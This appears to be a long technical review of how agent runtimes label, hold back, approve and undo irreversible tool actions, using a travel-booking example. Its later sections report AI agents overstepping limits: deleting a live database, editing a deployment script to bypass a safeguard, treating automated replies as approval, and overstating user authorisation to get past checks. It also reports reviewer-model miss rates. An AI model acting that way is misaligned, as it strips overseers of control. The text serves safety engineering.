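The runtime Atomix sorts effects in two ways (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, *Atomix*, 2026). It classes each effect as reversible, reversible at a cost, or irreversible. It also separates effects it can hold until commit from those it has to let happen at once. The classes come from an adapter, which is code that a developer writes for each tool. The adapter also contains the compensating action if there is one.

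Atomix relies on these labels to decide which emails to hold back. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on 1,200 emails, and it leaked none. Restoring snapshots and retrying produced 1,351 leaks, more than the number of emails because some went out twice.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes, which they developed for users who change their minds while an agent is working:

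| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing, so it needs no undo | Searching for hotels |
| Reversible | Has an exact opposite | Creating a file |
| Compensable | Has no exact opposite, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Has no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one | A settled payment |

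They also give each task a reversibility ratio, the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. If the travel agent has one tool for searching and one for each of its four actions, three of the five tools qualify, so the ratio is 0.6. According to Zhai and colleagues, an average of at least 40 percent of the agent's calls should then be costly or impossible to undo.

That follows only if the agent uses every tool equally often. An agent that searched 16 times and used each of the other tools once would make 2 such calls in 20, or 10 percent. A developer could also raise the ratio by adding search tools, without making the charge any easier to undo.

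For their experiment, Zhai and colleagues gave agents simulated tools and jobs such as arranging a trip, then changed the request partway through. Their method finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request and undoes the work from that point. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5. These were the averages with DeepSeek-V3:

| What the agent did about the change | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens |
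|---|---|---|---|
| Had the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Added the new request and carried on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as restarting and discarded far fewer steps. The set-up favoured this result. The change always arrived right after the first costly action and contradicted it, so there was usually only one step to discard and eight harmless ones to keep. The method used 17 percent more tokens than restarting. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the change.

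The ratio didn't predict the results well. When it was 1.0, the method scored 0.19 points below an agent that had the final request from the start. The gap was 0.77 at a ratio of 0.75, 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25. (The last figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 0.87.) Whether any of the tools had effects that were hard to undo seems to have mattered more than how many did.

### POLAR's graded score

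A class can't distinguish a $4 cancellation fee from a $300 one. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead calculate a score from 0 to 1 before each call that would change something. A person first describes each tool using five relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool undoes this one completely | *w* |
| Bounded reversibility | The effect is reversible while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
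| Compensation | Another tool undoes it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption | The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| External side effect | The tool sends a message or hands the matter to a person | 0 |

Here *w* is a number up to 1 that measures how confident the person is in the description. A language model can draft descriptions for new tools, but they don't take effect until a person approves them.

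POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action, working backward from the most recent step. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For the hotel, the $40 fee is a tenth of the price, so with full confidence the charge scores 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9 and POLAR allows it. The email scores 0, so POLAR blocks it.

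Because POLAR checks calls one at a time, it could let the agent write the file, update the row and charge the card, then block the email to the client. The company would have paid for a room without telling the client.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and business. POLAR raised the task score, which ranges from 0 to 1, in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered those of the two stronger ones. On shop tasks, it lowered gpt-oss-120B's score from 0.455 to 0.213.

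A runtime that blocks every action it considers irreversible can block actions the customer wants. In the shop results, POLAR blocked gpt-oss-120B's calls to return delivered items 150 times and its calls to exchange them 103 times, though customers often have good reason to ask for a return.

It is also unclear whether the airline gains came from the reversibility scores. Kang and colleagues tried a version limited to exact inverses. This version blocked nearly every change because the airline's tools have no exact inverses, partly because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. It raised one weak model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weaker models probably make more wrong changes, in which case blocking changes would help them whatever the reason for the block.

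The threshold has a large effect too. In one set of logged airline decisions, 36.6 percent had an undo plan that scored at least 0.80. The share was 17.6 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and 100 percent at 0.50.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. In this standard, a program called a server offers tools, and the agent's runtime connects to it. A server can attach hints to each tool. In a March post on these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project listed four that describe how a tool behaves, along with the values a runtime should assume when a server leaves them out:

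| Hint | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside parties? | Yes |

These were the defaults in March 2026. The Model Context Protocol project released a new version of the specification on 28 July. Its main change is a redesign that makes each request self-contained.

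The defaults assume the worst, but a server can override them falsely, for example by marking a tool that deletes the user's files as read-only. The specification therefore requires runtimes to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the design, Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked how a runtime could use a flag it couldn't trust. The project compromised by calling every flag a hint and letting each runtime decide how much weight to give it.

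Many servers provide no hints, and runtimes vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Most runtimes treat the user's decision to install a server as enough reason to trust it. The March post recommends enforcing guarantees by other means, such as network controls.

Even accurate hints don't show how far an action can be undone. An email adds a message and a charge adds a transaction, so a server could truthfully mark both tools as non-destructive. Overwriting the itinerary or the budget is destructive, but the company can restore either from a saved copy. A runtime that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would ask before the agent overwrote the itinerary or the budget, but not before it charged the card or emailed the client.

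### The trip booking under each scheme

This is how the schemes would probably classify the four actions, assuming that the company has saved the old file and row and that the hotel charges $40 to cancel:

| Scheme | File | Row | $400 charge | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning definition, with money included in the state | Reversible | Reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| Atomix | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible at a cost | Irreversible |
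| Zhai and colleagues | Reversible | Reversible | Irreversible as a payment, compensable as a booking | Compensable |
| POLAR, with full confidence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Protocol hints | Destructive | Destructive | Not destructive, open-world | Not destructive, open-world |

Apart from the protocol hints, the schemes classify the file and the row the same way. They classify the email differently because their standards for an acceptable repair differ. Zhai and colleagues accept a correction as compensation, while Mohammadi and colleagues treat the email as irreversible because the original message stays with the client.

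How the charge is classified depends on how the developer describes it. In Zhai and colleagues' travel task, booking a hotel is compensable and paying is irreversible, but many hotel websites do both in one call. A runtime that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would stop at the email under Atomix's labels, but under the other labels it would stop at the payment and send the email without asking.

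### Why one label per tool is too coarse

How much harm a tool can do depends on how it is called. A shell tool can list files or delete them, so no single label fits it. The command that deleted PocketOS's live database would have done little damage if the agent had given it the identifier of an empty test volume.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the state of the rest of the system. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup out of the agent's reach, but not if the file is the only copy. POLAR can express this through bounded reversibility, because it checks the condition against its current record of the data. But someone must first write the condition, and the runtime needs a way to check whether the backup exists.

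Scale can turn a minor problem into a serious one. Suppose an agent emails people the wrong date for an event, and one recipient in 200 acts on it before the correction arrives. A single wrong email will probably do no harm, but ten thousand will leave about 50 people with useless tickets or wasted days off. The agent might send all ten thousand with one call to the same tool it would use to send one.

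POLAR's score may measure the loss as a fraction of the price, so small and large losses can get the same score. A $40 fee on a $400 room and a $4,000 fee on a $40,000 group booking would both score 0.9. A travel company might let an agent risk the smaller fee without asking anyone, but probably not the larger one.

Some labels expire. Suppose the hotel allows cancellation for $40 until 10 June and gives no refund after that:

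| When the agent books | When someone notices the wrong week | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 3 June | $40 |
| 1 June | 12 June | $400 |
| 11 June | 11 June | $400 |

On 1 June the charge is reversible at a cost, and a runtime that checked the hotel's terms would label it correctly, but the company loses $400 if nobody notices the mistake for eleven days. The label would be more useful if the runtime compared the time left to undo the action with the time people usually take to find a mistake. If clients typically check their dates a week after booking, the company should treat a charge with a two-day cancellation window as irreversible.

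The class therefore applies to a particular call at a particular time. The tool's label can provide a cautious default, which the runtime then adjusts using the arguments, the current data and the other party's terms. An MCP working group is considering whether to evaluate some hints at runtime in this way.

### Asking a model to judge

A language model could make these adjustments, since it can read the arguments and the hotel's cancellation terms. But it can miss an irreversible action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and hold up an action that the company could easily have undone.

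The miss rate and the false alarm rate both matter because irreversible actions are usually a small share of the total. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 20 are irreversible, and a model that flags irreversible calls misses 10 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would let 2 irreversible calls through and flag 67 calls, of which only 18 would be irreversible. If almost three in four warnings are false, people may stop reading them carefully.

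Kang and colleagues' tests give some indirect evidence about models as judges. They compared POLAR with a method adapted from an earlier system, InferAct, in which GPT-4o-mini reviews each proposed change in the context of the conversation and can block it. The adapted method raised the task score in 9 of the 18 combinations, compared with 8 for POLAR. In the shop, it did better than POLAR with five of the six models, perhaps because reading the conversation helped it recognise returns that the customer had asked for.

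These scores measure how often the agent completed its task, so they don't show either error rate. Nobody labelled which of the 1,745 actions POLAR blocked were harmful, so the number of false alarms is unknown. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, and an old one by late 2026, so a current model might judge better.

Even a stronger model would need the right facts to classify an action. At PocketOS, the deletion command didn't show where the backups were. Before classifying the command, a model could have looked up the volume's contents and read Railway's warning about backups. If it still couldn't tell where the backups were, the cautious choice would have been to treat the deletion as irreversible.

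## Handling actions that cannot be undone: approval, delays and recoverable services

Before an irreversible action, a runtime can request a person's approval. But every request takes someone's time, and people who get too many stop reading them, so the runtime needs a rule for when to send one.

### When asking is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and *c* the cost of asking, including any delay. If the person would catch every mistake, the runtime should ask when

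*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to pay $5,000 to a supplier that gives no refunds, and 0.5 percent of such payments are mistakes. The expected loss is 0.005 × $5,000 = $25. A two-minute review by an employee paid $60 an hour costs $2, so the runtime should require approval. If the company could reverse a mistaken payment for $1, the expected loss would be half a cent, and the review would waste money. This assumes someone notices the mistake in time to reverse it.

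At the same error rate, the travel agent's $400 hotel charge has an expected loss of 20 cents if the company can cancel for $40. If the room is non-refundable, the expected loss is $2, the same as the cost of asking.

Companies have to estimate *p*, usually from few mistakes. If a company finds 5 mistakes in 1,000 past payments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.16 percent. For the $5,000 payment, the expected loss is then between $8 and $58, and the runtime should ask at either end of that range. For the non-refundable room, it is between $0.65 and $4.65, so the company can't tell from its record whether the runtime should ask. Making the wrong choice for the room costs only a dollar or two per booking.

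A clean record can also be misleading. After 1,000 payments without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, so the expected loss on a $5,000 payment could be as high as $15. The company would need about 7,500 payments without a mistake to be reasonably confident that asking for approval wasn't worth $2.

Large errors in *L* do more harm. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, which would have made the loss close to zero. A runtime that takes its estimate of the loss from the agent will skip the question when the agent has misunderstood what it is about to do.

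### How carefully people check

People don't catch every mistake. If they catch a fraction *q*, asking is worthwhile only when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Most requests are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

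More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

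Asking about the $5,000 payment early in the session would therefore save an average of $4.25, but asking after 50 other questions would save an average of $1.25, less than the $2 the question costs. Asking about a harmless command also takes attention away from later requests, which counts against asking.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a company's database. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces most of these requests. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that a company shouldn't count on approval alone to stop an irreversible mistake.

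People seem to give plans more thought than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, but the gap suggests that the travel company should ask for approval once, for the whole booking, instead of for each tool call.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

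### A model as the first reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky tool calls in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

This reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so showing them every command after the model's review would have added little protection.

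The reviewer did slightly worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the project's shared history.

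Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams. This leaves him with few enough approval requests that he can read them properly.

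### What the approver needs to see

A request to approve a single tool call rarely includes enough information, as Chen and colleagues point out. It usually leaves out where the data came from, what other effects are waiting and how much the runtime could roll back. For the hotel booking, the difference might look like this:

| Detail | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Use the payment tool | Charge the client's card for a hotel room |
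| Target | Booking 5018 | Arrival 14 June; the client asked for 21 June |
| Amount | Not shown | $400, of which $360 is refundable |
| Time limit | Not shown | Refundable until 10 June; this approval expires at 3 p.m. today |

The poor request gives an employee no way to notice the wrong week before approving it. The runtime should fill in the useful request from the actual call and the client's original message, because a summary by the agent would repeat its misunderstanding.

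An approval request most needs to show the exact target when the agent has guessed it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval request that gave the job's full name and owner, rather than just "Cancel the job?", would have revealed the guess.

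The approver may also need to know what the action would destroy. Auto mode now gives its reviewer the current state of the project before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work.

The runtime also has to check that a person has answered the approval request, because an automated message such as an out-of-office reply isn't approval. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking tasks in which the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra often asked for permission (81 percent), but sometimes (27 percent) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning showed that it recognised the messages as automated. The runtime should therefore hold an action such as a payment until a person approves it through a channel the agent can't use.

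### What models learn to do before risky actions

AI companies also train models to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across edits the user had made during the job. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarding the model for leaving those edits alone. The score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88, according to OwnYourAI's copy of the card's table.

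*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects users' reports of the same problem with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One user said it had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup, and another lost a live database after it ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had requested. In all the reported cases, the users had given the model full access with no sandbox.

OpenAI trained Astra, released in September 2026, to follow a confirmation policy. The policy is part of the deployed agent's instructions and lists when it must stop for the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplaces with and without this policy. These are the percentages of unwanted outcomes:

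| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra, which already behaved better without it. It eliminated destructive actions from the results, but some unauthorised payments and messages remained, and a runtime can't roll those back. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, so 4.3 percent is probably well above the rate in everyday use.

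OpenAI also replayed 54,218 more ordinary coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. When OpenAI left out cases where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags.

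Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier Claude models, but accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Anthropic's monitoring also found cases of the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses.

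OpenAI reports that Astra had unintended outcomes 74.7 percent less often than Fable 5.1 on a test of computer use, but OpenAI designed and ran that test. Newer models also aren't guaranteed to improve. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and reporting what it had done.

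### How long a window has to be

The service that receives a request can also make the action recoverable, by leaving some time before it becomes final. This helps only if someone notices the mistake during that time. If people discover mistakes at a steady rate, after an average time *m*, a window of length *w* will catch this share of them:

1 − e^(−*w*/*m*)

| Window | Share caught if people take a day on average | Share caught if they take a week |
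|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 0.6% |
| 48 hours | 86% | 25% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 63% |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | 99% |

A 48-hour window would therefore reduce the $25 expected loss on the supplier payment to about $3.40 if people took a day on average to find mistakes and cancelling cost nothing. If they took a week on average, the expected loss would still be about $19.

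### Deletion that takes effect later

Services that delay deletion usually take the data out of use immediately but keep it for a while. This works well because people notice the mistake long before the service erases the data. When a live database disappears, for example, customers complain within minutes.

On 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS's loss, another customer lost a volume through the same API command, which Railway's 48-hour window didn't cover. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the window to its API. According to Abdelwahab, it now also delays deleting the backups and plans to make clearer how much access each kind of token gives.

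Railway has to store the data for two more days, and customers have to wait even if they want it gone sooner, for instance because it contains personal information. The delay can also cause confusion. In August, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that a volume was still listed after being deleted, even after several repeats of the command. The deletion had worked, but the success message didn't mention the 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and try something more drastic, so the reply should include the time when the deletion becomes final.

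A recovery window doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake in time or if the deletion bypasses the window. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the image-recognition model host Roboflow, describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, but emptying the folder deletes them immediately. An agent with permission to delete items and empty the trash needs only one more call to make the loss permanent. Deleting a project also cancels any training in progress, and restoring the project presumably doesn't bring that training back.

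### Holds on money and rooms

A hotel can authorise a card payment, which makes the client's bank set aside $400, and capture the money later. If the company notices before capture that the booking is for the wrong week, the hotel can release the hold instead of issuing a refund. The client can't use that $400 while the hold is in place. Releasing the hold is only possible until the hotel captures the payment, which at a prepaid rate may be seconds after authorisation. Even before then, the hotel's terms may allow it to capture a cancellation fee.

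An expiring reservation puts the cost on the hotel, which may turn away other guests while it holds the room. If a two-day hold lowers the chance of selling a $400 room by 5 percentage points, it costs the hotel $20 on average. Hotels may therefore charge for holds or refuse them in busy weeks, especially if agents start reserving rooms at ten hotels for every trip.

If nobody acts during the window, a delayed deletion becomes final, but an unconfirmed reservation lapses. A reservation therefore protects the company from a wrong booking that nobody has checked, but the client can lose a correct one if an employee is ill and doesn't confirm it.

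### Delayed sending

Some email services wait before sending a message. Gmail waits at most 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who spots a typo while clicking "send" but almost useless for an agent working unattended. A company could set its mail server to hold an agent's messages for an hour. The server would then send each message whether or not anyone had looked at it, unlike a runtime's outbox, which waits for a check.

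A longer delay helps less with email than with deletion because a waiting message has no visible effect that would alert anyone to a mistake. Someone has to open the queue and read the message, and any mistake they miss is still sent. The delay also makes the message reach the recipient later, which matters if it is about a flight that leaves in 50 minutes.

### Limits on amount and number

A limit doesn't make an action recoverable, but it caps the loss. The approval rule gives a starting point for setting one. If 0.5 percent of payments are mistakes and asking costs $2, the company should ask about any non-refundable payment above

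$2 / 0.005 = $400

Payments below a set limit can go through without approval. The company also needs a daily limit on total spending, because an agent that has misread a date may repeat the mistake in every booking it makes that day. With only a limit per payment, fifty wrong bookings at $400 each could cost the company $20,000.

Limits on the number of operations work in the same way. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode's reviewer stopped it, but a limit of ten such operations an hour would have contained most of the damage without relying on a model's judgement.

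A limit delays legitimate large jobs, which must wait for someone to raise it. It also doesn't prevent mistakes below the limit, such as a single email with the wrong dates.

The bank or the mail service should enforce the limit, because an agent may be able to change a limit stored in its own files. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a safeguard allowed only code from a project's main branch to go live. The user had asked for an emergency release from another branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to release the code.

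## What an undoable environment lets a system guarantee

Approval requests, delays and limits reduce the harm an agent can do, but they don't rule it out. A company may want a stronger guarantee, for example that no agent can permanently delete its bookings, however badly the model misreads a task. A runtime can try to provide that guarantee by predicting each action's effects. It can also run the action in an environment where it can be undone, then check the result.

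### Predicting harm before it happens

A shield blocks any action that would leave the agent without a guaranteed way to avoid breaking a rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. In one of their examples, a car is heading for a cliff, and the shield has to act before the car reaches the edge because a fast car can't stop at once.

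Suppose a car on a track of squares can change its speed by at most one each turn, and then moves forward as many squares as its new speed. It is at speed 2 with four squares left before the edge. If it speeds up to 3, it will have one square left and will go over the edge on the next turn even if it brakes to 2. If it stays at 2, it will have two squares left and can still stop by braking to 1 and then to 0. The shield therefore blocks speeding up and allows the car to stay at 2 or brake to 1.

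A program finds the dangerous situations by treating the task as a game between the agent and its environment. It starts with the forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into one already on the list, until there are no more to add. The shield then keeps the agent out of all of them. The guarantee holds however badly the agent has learned, but it requires a model of the environment. The model can be simple as long as it includes everything the real environment might do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates such a model automatically from a small grid world and computes the shield once, before training.

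Language-model agents can have shields too if their tools are simple enough. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from a company's written procedures. In its main example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance first, must not book a flight for less than 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and economy is full. Claude Opus 5 translates the procedures into logical formulas, and a program uses them to work out which tool calls are safe at each point. The shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests a permitted next step. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class.

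With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini got 61 percent of simulated airline tasks right in all five attempts, up from 34 percent without it. On shop tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23 to 26 percent. Anand and colleagues can't guarantee that the formulas match the written procedures, and they need a second language model to turn the client's request into facts the formulas can use.

### Why free-form commands are hard to predict

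The text of a shell command may not show what the command will do. Suppose the travel agent runs `python tidy.py`. The script could delete three temporary files or every client's itinerary. To predict the result, a shield would need a model of the script, the files on the machine and any service the script contacts. No general method can predict what every program will do.

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to judge from the text of shell commands whether they are dangerous. Their program removes common disguises, checks which files a command names, compares it with known dangerous patterns, and sends doubtful cases to a language model. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, it wrongly flagged 0.91 percent of the harmless ones, and its overall score implies that it caught about three-quarters of the dangerous ones. It takes about two milliseconds per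 command, so it is a quick first filter. But it judges each command without the user's request or the earlier steps, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it recovers a command's full meaning.

Even a much better classifier wouldn't support a guarantee. Suppose a company's agents attempt 5,000 irreversible actions a year and a classifier catches 99 percent of them. It misses

5,000 × 0.01 = 50

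Someone may have wanted most of the 50 actions, but the company can't promise that for all of them. The classifier would have to miss no more than about one irreversible action in 100,000 to have a 95 percent chance of no misses in a year.

Researchers in reinforcement learning tried to have agents learn from experience which situations they could get out of. Kang and colleagues, who designed POLAR, trace this work to *Leave No Trace*, a 2017 paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues. Its agent learned to estimate whether it could return to its starting point, and turned back when its chances looked poor. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to estimate which of two situations comes first. If glasses go from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking one is probably irreversible. The same year, Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues added a learned estimate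 of risk and a separate way of steering back to safety. POLAR keeps the graded score but replaces learning with hand-written relations. Learned estimates suit a robot that can practise in a simulator, but an AI travel agent can't safely learn that emails are irreversible by sending wrong ones to clients.

### Checking the result instead

With undo, the runtime can run `tidy.py` without predicting what it will do. It runs the script on a private copy of the files, with the network blocked, and lists what changed. It commits the change if the script removed three temporary files, but discards the copy if the script removed 3,000 itineraries, leaving the real ones untouched.

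This also leaves fewer irreversible actions for a classifier to catch. If the runtime can make 4,900 of the 5,000 irreversible actions recoverable, a classifier with the same 99 percent success rate misses, on average, one of the remaining 100.

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that people check agents' actions after execution instead of approving them beforehand, which was the usual practice. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it. They made an exception for work such as an audit report, where the process may matter more than the result.

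Their runtime, also called GoEx, offers two ways to undo a change. Versioning keeps a database transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change, or saves versions of files in Git. It can guarantee a return to the old database state, but it slows the system down and can make other users wait. With reversal, everyone can keep working, and a language model writes an action meant to cancel the first one.

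GoEx tests a reversal before relying on it. For a database, the model invents a small version of the data, and GoEx runs the action and its reversal on it to check whether the original data comes back. This test can miss faults. If the only invented client has a budget of $2,000, a reversal that always writes $2,000 will pass, but it will restore the wrong budget for a real client who had $1,800.

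Patil and colleagues acknowledge that reversals written by a model are not guaranteed to work. For calls to web services, GoEx records whether each reversal worked, so the model should be wrong about a given call at most once. Even one failed reversal is too many if the call deleted a live database. Developers who need certainty can instead restrict the agent to calls whose reversals they have written themselves.

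When an action can't be reversed, GoEx limits the damage by restricting access, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. The first version decided which passwords an agent needed by searching the user's request for the name of a service, so a request that included "don't touch my bank account" could give the agent access to the bank.

GoEx also defines undo broadly. Its examples include deleting a Slack message after sending it, although a colleague may already have read it. Later runtimes such as Cordon and Atomix hold messages back for this reason.

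### The argument for a guarantee

An undoable environment can support a firm promise if three conditions hold:

1. Every effect of the agent passes through the runtime, with no way around it. This is complete mediation.
2. Until the commit, the runtime can either undo each effect exactly or is still holding it back.
3. The check at the commit rejects every task that contains a forbidden effect.

It follows that no forbidden effect becomes permanent. If the agent causes one, the runtime will have handled it, because mediation is complete, and can still undo or drop it when the check runs. The check rejects the task, so the runtime undoes or drops the effect.

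The argument makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds whether the model makes an honest mistake, follows instructions hidden in a web page, or tries to cause harm. It doesn't show that any work gets done, since a runtime that rejected every task would meet all three conditions. Each condition can also fail in practice.

### Effects that bypass the runtime

Suppose the travel company installs a plugin that formats itineraries, and the plugin also uploads a copy of each one to its maker's server. The runtime records only that the call changed one file. If the check fails, the runtime restores the file, but the client's travel plans stay on the server.

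Cordon can preserve the guarantee by rejecting such a plugin. Its other option is to record the call, which only helps someone investigate afterwards. Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, therefore limit its guarantees to operations that stay inside the runtime and have effects it can observe.

Complete mediation comes from 1970s computer security research. Researchers required the component that controlled access, called a reference monitor, to handle every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to reason about. The last requirement is hard to meet in an agent runtime, which depends on so much other software. In *Agent libOS*, Zhang lists what the runtime has to trust, including the operating system, the storage system, the Python interpreter and the people who approve requests. Some tool servers run as ordinary programs with the rights of the user's account.

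Zhang therefore takes a blocked action to show only that the agent failed by that route, not that it had no other. Agent libOS also requires every operation to have authorisation and a record before it starts, but there is a known exception, a security check on a Git project that runs earlier. The exception may be harmless, because the check only reads data and Agent libOS repeats it later under the normal rule. But complete mediation allows no exceptions, and a company can assess an exception only if someone has documented it.

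### Actions with the wrong label

Even when the runtime handles an effect, a wrong label can make it release the effect too early, as happened with the email tool in one of the Atomix tests. A label can also be right for a command but wrong for what follows from it, as when the command fires a database trigger that contacts the hotel.

Careful labelling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kang and colleagues had people write POLAR's labels so that others could inspect them, but note that the labels can still be wrong. They describe the undo plan that POLAR finds as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work.

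A safer design blocks the network by default and holds everything that would cross the boundary, including calls that look harmless, instead of using labels to decide what may leave. Treating a harmless call as dangerous then only delays it. But searches have to go through immediately, and each such exception still depends on a judgement about what those calls can do.

### Histories that look the same

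A check can fail because it receives too little information, however well someone has designed it. Chen and colleagues give a formal version of their point that a safeguard must treat alike any tasks that look alike to it. Let *H* be the full history of a task, including what people asked for and what the agent read and did. Let π(*H*) be the part of the history that a safeguard can observe. Suppose *H* contains a forbidden effect, another history *H*′ doesn't, and

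π(*H*) = π(*H*′)

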